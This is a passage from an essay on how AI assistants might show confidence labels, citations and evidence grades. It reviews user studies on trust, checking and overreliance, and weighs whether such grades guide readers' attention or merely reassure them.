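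On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. They rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The confidence marking therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. This may be because participants had no decision to make and saw only one still image.

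After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected trust. But people lost more trust in a chatbot that had shown high confidence, which gives developers a reason to grade answers honestly.

Eight interviews from the same project suggest another reason for the weak effects. The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share taken from the source. Samet's captains also disagreed about what "fairly reliable" meant, but they knew it described the source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked. Someone who reads "85 percent" that way has less reason to check than someone who reads it as a 15 percent chance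 of error.

### Choosing a display

A designer has to decide whether to mark every claim or only the doubtful ones. Li and Aral tested both by colouring text according to the AI's confidence. Both versions lowered trust, and marking only the doubtful text lowered it more. People who saw the colours also clicked less and spent less time on the results, the opposite of what a designer would want. Warren and colleagues summarise an experiment by Jessica Bo and two colleagues in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

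Kim and colleagues found more evidence of checking. Participants said they had searched the web for 34 percent of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23 percent of those without one. These figures are self-reported, and participants did not click the assistant's links more often. When the hedges were impersonal, participants spent longer on hedged questions, 2.2 minutes instead of 1.8. Kim's participants had to submit an answer, while Li and Aral's only had to rate what they read, so it is plausible that a mark prompts checking mainly when people need the answer for something.

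Marking only the doubtful claims could also make readers more likely to believe the unmarked ones. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false news headlines had this effect on headlines without a warning, though their experiments did not test claims from AI assistants. Letting readers open a grade for every claim might help, because they would not have to take a missing mark to mean "verified", but nobody has tested this.

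There is little evidence that a bare percentage helps people much, and good evidence that they misread it. A reason seems better, since "no document found" or "the notice is from 2024" gives the reader something to do. But the evidence on explanations counts against long ones. A general account of how AI search works, which Li and Aral also tested, had no effect on trust on average, but raised it among people who had never used generative AI. A reason should therefore be short and about the particular claim. If the assistant also shows a probability, it should explain what the number means, for example "about 8 in 10 claims with this grade are true".

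In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, people preferred excerpts of the supporting passage to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check, and they liked drop-down panels better than pop-ups. These preferences don't show that readers catch more errors with excerpts, though that is plausible. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four citation displays with none, and only the sidebar made people agree more with the claims they read about. A passage that is always visible may persuade people who don't read it closely.

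The remaining choice is whether the assistant should ask for a check before a high-stakes action. If the voter tells it to put the ballot deadline in a calendar, it could first open the clerk's notice and ask the voter to confirm the date. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested similar interruptions with an AI that suggested changes to meals. They made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click to reveal it. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when the AI only added explanations, but they disliked the designs that worked best. That supports interrupting people only occasionally, when a mistake would be serious, though whether this would prevent missed deadlines is untested. Microsoft warns in its design guidance that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them on actual users.

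### Reassurance or a guide to attention

Critics can argue that grades will mostly reassure people. Readers already trust answers with invented references, and an evidence grade looks more official than a link. Grades also shift work from the company to the user. A newspaper is supposed to hold a doubtful claim until a reporter has checked it, but a company can let its assistant present the claim marked as doubtful and leave the checking to millions of people who lack the time and training to do it. If a user relies on the claim and misses a deadline, the company can say that it gave a warning.

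The argument for grades is that readers have little time for checking and currently use it badly. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them false, and the software marks five claims as doubtful, including three of the false ones. A reader who checks the five marked claims will catch three errors, compared with an average of one for a reader who checks five claims at random. Even a reader who becomes complacent and checks only two of the marked claims will catch 1.2 on average. With these invented numbers, readers would catch fewer errors than they do by checking at random only if the grades led them to cut their checking by more than two-thirds.

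The fourth false claim is the critics' best example. It has no mark, so nobody checks it, and readers may believe it more firmly than they would have without any grades. If it gives the wrong ballot deadline, catching three errors about opening hours doesn't make up for missing it. So what people check has to depend on how much harm an error would do, as well as on the grade.

On present evidence, the critics are right that citations and confidence labels, as assistants usually show them, raise or lower trust without reliably helping people tell true claims from false ones. Few people open the sources. The arithmetic behind using grades to direct readers' attention is sound, but it works only if the grades separate true claims from false ones and readers act on them. An experiment could test this by giving people real tasks with and without grades, then counting the false claims they acted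 on and the true ones they rejected.

Software can do some of the checking so that the user doesn't have to. Before an assistant marks the ballot deadline as doubtful, the software can search for the clerk's current notice and compare the dates. If it finds the notice, the assistant can correct the answer and show the passage. Otherwise, the assistant can mark the deadline as doubtful, tell the voter what is missing, and give the clerk's phone number.
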